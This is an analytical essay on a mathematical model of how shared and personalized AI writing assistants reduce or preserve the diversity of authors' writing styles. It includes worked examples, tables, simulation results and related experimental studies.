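The model treats a style as a probability distribution over linguistic features, such as word choices or sentence constructions. With only two features, a writer might use a contraction ("don't") 80% of the time and the full form ("do not") 20% of the time. Each author i has a preferred style rᵢ, which never changes, and a current style pᵢ. The author's assistant writes in a style qᵢ. In each round, the author's current style moves part of the way towards

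(1 − λ)rᵢ + λqᵢ

The conformity strength λ runs from 0, for an author who ignores the assistant's style, to 1, for one who adopts it completely. Thejaswi and colleagues compare three kinds of assistant:

- **Fixed and shared.** Everyone uses the same assistant, and its style never changes.
- **Retrained and shared.** Everyone uses the same assistant, and its style moves towards the average of its users' current styles, P.
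- **Personalized.** Each author has a separate assistant, whose style moves towards ρpᵢ + (1 − ρ)P. The degree of personalization, ρ, is 1 if the assistant learns only from its own user. If ρ is 0, all the assistants learn the same thing and behave like a retrained shared one.

If λ is below 1, styles eventually stop changing in all three cases. With personalized assistants, the final styles satisfy

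pᵢ = (1 − λ)rᵢ + λqᵢ and qᵢ = ρpᵢ + (1 − ρ)P

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

(1 − ρλ)pᵢ = (1 − λ)rᵢ + λ(1 − ρ)P

If everyone has the same λ, subtracting the equation for another author j removes P:

pᵢ − pⱼ = [(1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ)] × (rᵢ − rⱼ)

With either kind of shared assistant, the factor is 1 − λ, so retraining the assistant moves the common norm but does not change the differences between authors.

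Squared spread is half the average squared distance between pairs of authors. For a single feature, this is the variance. Personalization multiplies squared spread by 1/(1 − ρλ)² compared with a shared assistant.

Suppose the only two authors are Anna, who prefers contractions 80% of the time, and Ben, who prefers them 20% of the time. The fixed assistant uses contractions 10% of the time, and λ is 0.8.

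| Assistant | Anna | Ben | Gap (points) | Squared spread, as a share of that among preferred styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 60 | 100% |
| Fixed and shared | 24% | 12% | 12 | 4% |
| Retrained and shared (ρ = 0) | 56% | 44% | 12 | 4% |
| Personalized, ρ = 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 20 | 11% |
| Personalized, ρ = 0.9 | 71% | 29% | 43 | 51% |
| Personalized, ρ = 1 | 80% | 20% | 60 | 100% |

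Raising ρ from 0 to 0.5 recovers only 7 percentage points of the squared spread, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 recovers 49. This is because the assistant learns from text that it has already pulled towards the average, so even a small weight on the population's writing pulls the author towards the average again in every round.

How much personalization a population needs depends on how strongly people conform. The next table gives the squared spread for other values of λ.

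| Conformity strength | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.2 | 64% | 79% | 95% | 100% |
| λ = 0.5 | 25% | 44% | 83% | 100% |
| λ = 0.8 | 4% | 11% | 51% | 100% |
| λ = 0.95 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 12% | 100% |

Partial personalization works well when people conform little, but then there is less variety to restore.

### The simulation

Thejaswi and colleagues also simulated 100 authors with ten abstract features for 200 rounds, and repeated the simulation 100 times. They drew the styles at random and gave each author a different λ between 0 and 1. They measured diversity by the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between authors, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

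Diversity fell from about 0.175 to 0.057 with no personalization (ρ = 0), to about 0.095 at ρ = 2/3, and only to 0.171 with full personalization (ρ = 1). Two thirds of full personalization therefore produced only about a third of the possible gain, so most of the gain comes at high ρ also when people conform to different degrees. The equations guarantee that each author returns to their preferred style at ρ = 1, so the near-complete recovery there is not independent evidence that personalization works.

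In the simulation, diversity dropped below its final level around the fifth round and then partly recovered. All the personalized assistants start from the same base style, so they first pull everyone's writing towards it and then grow apart. A short experiment could therefore find that personalized assistants make writing more alike even if most of that effect would later disappear.

Retraining a shared assistant lowered diversity in the simulation, although the formula predicts no change in spread. The two results differ partly because the simulation measures diversity with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which depends on how common a feature is as well as on the gap between authors. Anna and Ben's 12-point gap therefore scores about 1.7 times as high with the fixed assistant as with the retrained one.

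The other reason is that the simulated authors conformed to the assistant to different degrees. Suppose two authors both prefer contractions 50% of the time, one with a λ of 0.2 and the other with 0.8. A fixed assistant that uses contractions 10% of the time moves them to 42% and 18%, opening a gap between them. Retraining moves the assistant to 50%, which closes the gap. The additional variety under the fixed assistant came from differences in how much people followed it, not from differences in their preferences.

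### Why people might conform too much

People may choose how far to conform, so Thejaswi and colleagues also model λ as each author's choice in a game where everyone uses the same fixed assistant. Each author weighs the reward for writing close to the norm (*b*), which readers may find clearer or more polished; the penalty for departing from their own preferred style (*c*); and the value of being different from other authors (θ). The weights *b*, *c* and θ each multiply half of a squared distance.

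Let σ = 1 − λ be the share of distinctiveness that an author keeps, and *d* the distance between the author's preferred style and the norm. If authors differ from the norm in unrelated directions, the part of the payoff that an author controls is

(d²/2) × [(θ − b)σ² − c(1 − σ)²]

When *b* is greater than θ, this is highest at σ = c/(b + c − θ). But the distance between two authors benefits both of them. When Anna conforms, everyone who values standing out, including people who never conform, has one fewer distinctive writer to contrast with. If all authors have the same weights, counting this effect replaces θ with 2θ, so the best choice for the group is σ = c/(b + c − 2θ), provided *b* is greater than 2θ.

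With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and θ = 1, each author keeps a third of their distinctiveness, but the group would do best if each kept half. Squared spread is proportional to σ², so it falls to 1/9 of its original value instead of 1/4. The price of monoculture is the ratio of the best squared spread to the actual one, which here is 2.25. If θ is 2, authors keep half of their distinctiveness when they should keep all of it, and the ratio rises to 4. If θ is 0, the ratio is 1, because conformity is then only useful standardisation.

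People may be only slightly worse off even when the price is high. In the case where the price is 2.25, the average payoff falls only from −0.25d² to about −0.28d².

The assumption of unrelated directions also limits these formulas to at most nine authors when there are ten features, so they do not apply to the simulated population of 100. If two authors both use far more contractions than the norm, the one closer to the norm can become more different from the other by conforming further. Thejaswi and colleagues acknowledge that one author's conformity can then benefit the other.

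Experimental evidence indicates that rewards affect conformity. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two randomised trials in which people wrote with or without GPT-5 mini. Some participants were rewarded for originality compared with their peers, and others for technical quality. In the larger trial, 400 people wrote a short pitch for a camera. Among those with AI, the median share of text taken from it was 67% for people rewarded for originality and 87% for people rewarded for quality. The pitches rewarded for originality were also significantly more varied on six of seven embedding measures. The smaller trial, with 200 story writers, found a difference in the same direction, but it was not significant.

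This supports the premise that people adjust how much they conform, but it does not test whether they conform more than is best for everyone. Most participants either relied heavily on the AI's text or used little of it. It is therefore unrealistic to assume that everyone conforms equally, and retraining a shared assistant probably affects spread in practice.

The game does not include personalized assistants. Even with a perfectly personalized assistant, people would still be rewarded for writing standard prose, so they might ask it to write in the common style.

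### If the assistant learns imperfectly

The predicted full recovery requires an assistant that reproduces its user's style exactly. If the assistant captures only a share *f* of what distinguishes the user and fills in the rest with a generic style, the formula for spread holds with fρ in place of ρ. With λ at 0.8 and ρ at 1, an assistant that captures 90% of the difference preserves 51% of the squared spread, and one that captures 60% preserves only 15%. Wang and colleagues found that current systems working from writing samples fall short of full imitation, and Han and colleagues found the same for systems trained for individual users.

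Small consistent errors also build up. If Anna's fully personalized assistant always uses contractions 2 points less often than she does, she ends up 8 points below her preference, because the assistant keeps lowering her usage as it learns from her. The error grows by a factor of λ/(1 − λ), which is 4 in this case. An error that all assistants share would shift everyone without changing the spread. Errors that differ between users could increase the spread, but the extra variety would not reflect anyone's preferences.

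An assistant might also learn the average style of a group, such as people of the same age and profession, instead of the individual's. Personalization would then restore differences between groups, but the squared spread within each group would stay at 4%, however high ρ was.

### If preferences change

The equations assume that authors are always pulled back towards a fixed preference. If people instead come to prefer the way they already write, partial personalization only delays the loss of variety, and full personalization is needed to prevent it. For example, if preferences move a tenth of the way towards current writing in each period and λ is 0.8, the gap between two authors' preferences halves in about 8 periods with a shared assistant and in about 24 with ρ at 0.9.

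The evidence on lasting change is mixed. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) found that students who had used ChatGPT still had more similar ideas after losing access to it, but the study had only 61 participants. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), access to AI changed the similarity of students' texts by just 0.003, compared with an average of 0.788 without access. Neither result directly measures preferences.

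### If conformity depends on the assistant

Thejaswi and colleagues treat λ and ρ as independent, but people may rely more on an assistant that sounds like them. Zhang and colleagues found this with style profiles, although the share of AI text that people keep is not the same as λ. A large enough increase in λ would cancel the benefit of personalization. With ρ at 0.5, an increase from 0.8 to about 0.89 would be enough.

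Retraining could also change how much people conform. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models users who decide how much effort to spend on explaining what they want. People with common tastes accept the default output, people with less common tastes give more instructions, and those with the most unusual tastes write without AI. People in the middle end up with the output furthest from what they wanted, because the default is just good enough for them to accept.

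In this model, the assistant gives a user's message the weight V/(V + N), where V is the variance of preferences it expects and N is the noise in the message. The rest goes to the average preference. If V and N are both 1, the message moves the output halfway from the average to what the user described. If retraining on similar texts reduces V to 0.25, the same message moves it only a fifth of the way. Users then have to work harder to get the same result, some give up, and the next round of training text is even less varied.

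Retraining can therefore shrink the spread with each round, though it has no effect when conformity is fixed and equal. If everyone uses the assistant and there is a limit to how unusual preferences can be, all outputs eventually become identical. Unlike model collapse, this happens even if training loses no information.

Castro and colleagues agree with Thejaswi's group that personalization helps. In their model, personalization reduces the effort people need to communicate their preferences, and it can restore diversity completely if that effort falls fast enough. Diversity in the model also never falls below a certain level if people can choose to write without AI.

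### What the equations cannot predict

Thejaswi and colleagues did not estimate λ or ρ from data, so their model cannot forecast how much variety a real population will lose. With ρ at 0.9, the predicted squared spread falls from 83% to 12% as λ rises from 0.5 to 0.95.

The equations suggest a way to estimate ρ. Once styles have settled, the difference between two users' assistants should be ρ times the difference between the users. The diversity among assistants, measured as squared spread, should therefore be ρ² times the diversity among users. In the simulation with ρ at two thirds, diversity was 0.041 among assistants and 0.095 among users, a ratio of 0.43, close to the expected 0.44. To estimate λ, researchers could randomly assign people assistants with different styles and track how far each person's writing moves over several months.

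Even accurate estimates would not predict within-user diversity. An assistant that gives Anna the same letter every time, with contractions in 80% of the possible places, has the same average style as one that writes her a new letter each time with contractions at the same rate. The equations give the same result for both assistants, so they would not detect the kind of narrowing that Tan and colleagues found with memory.
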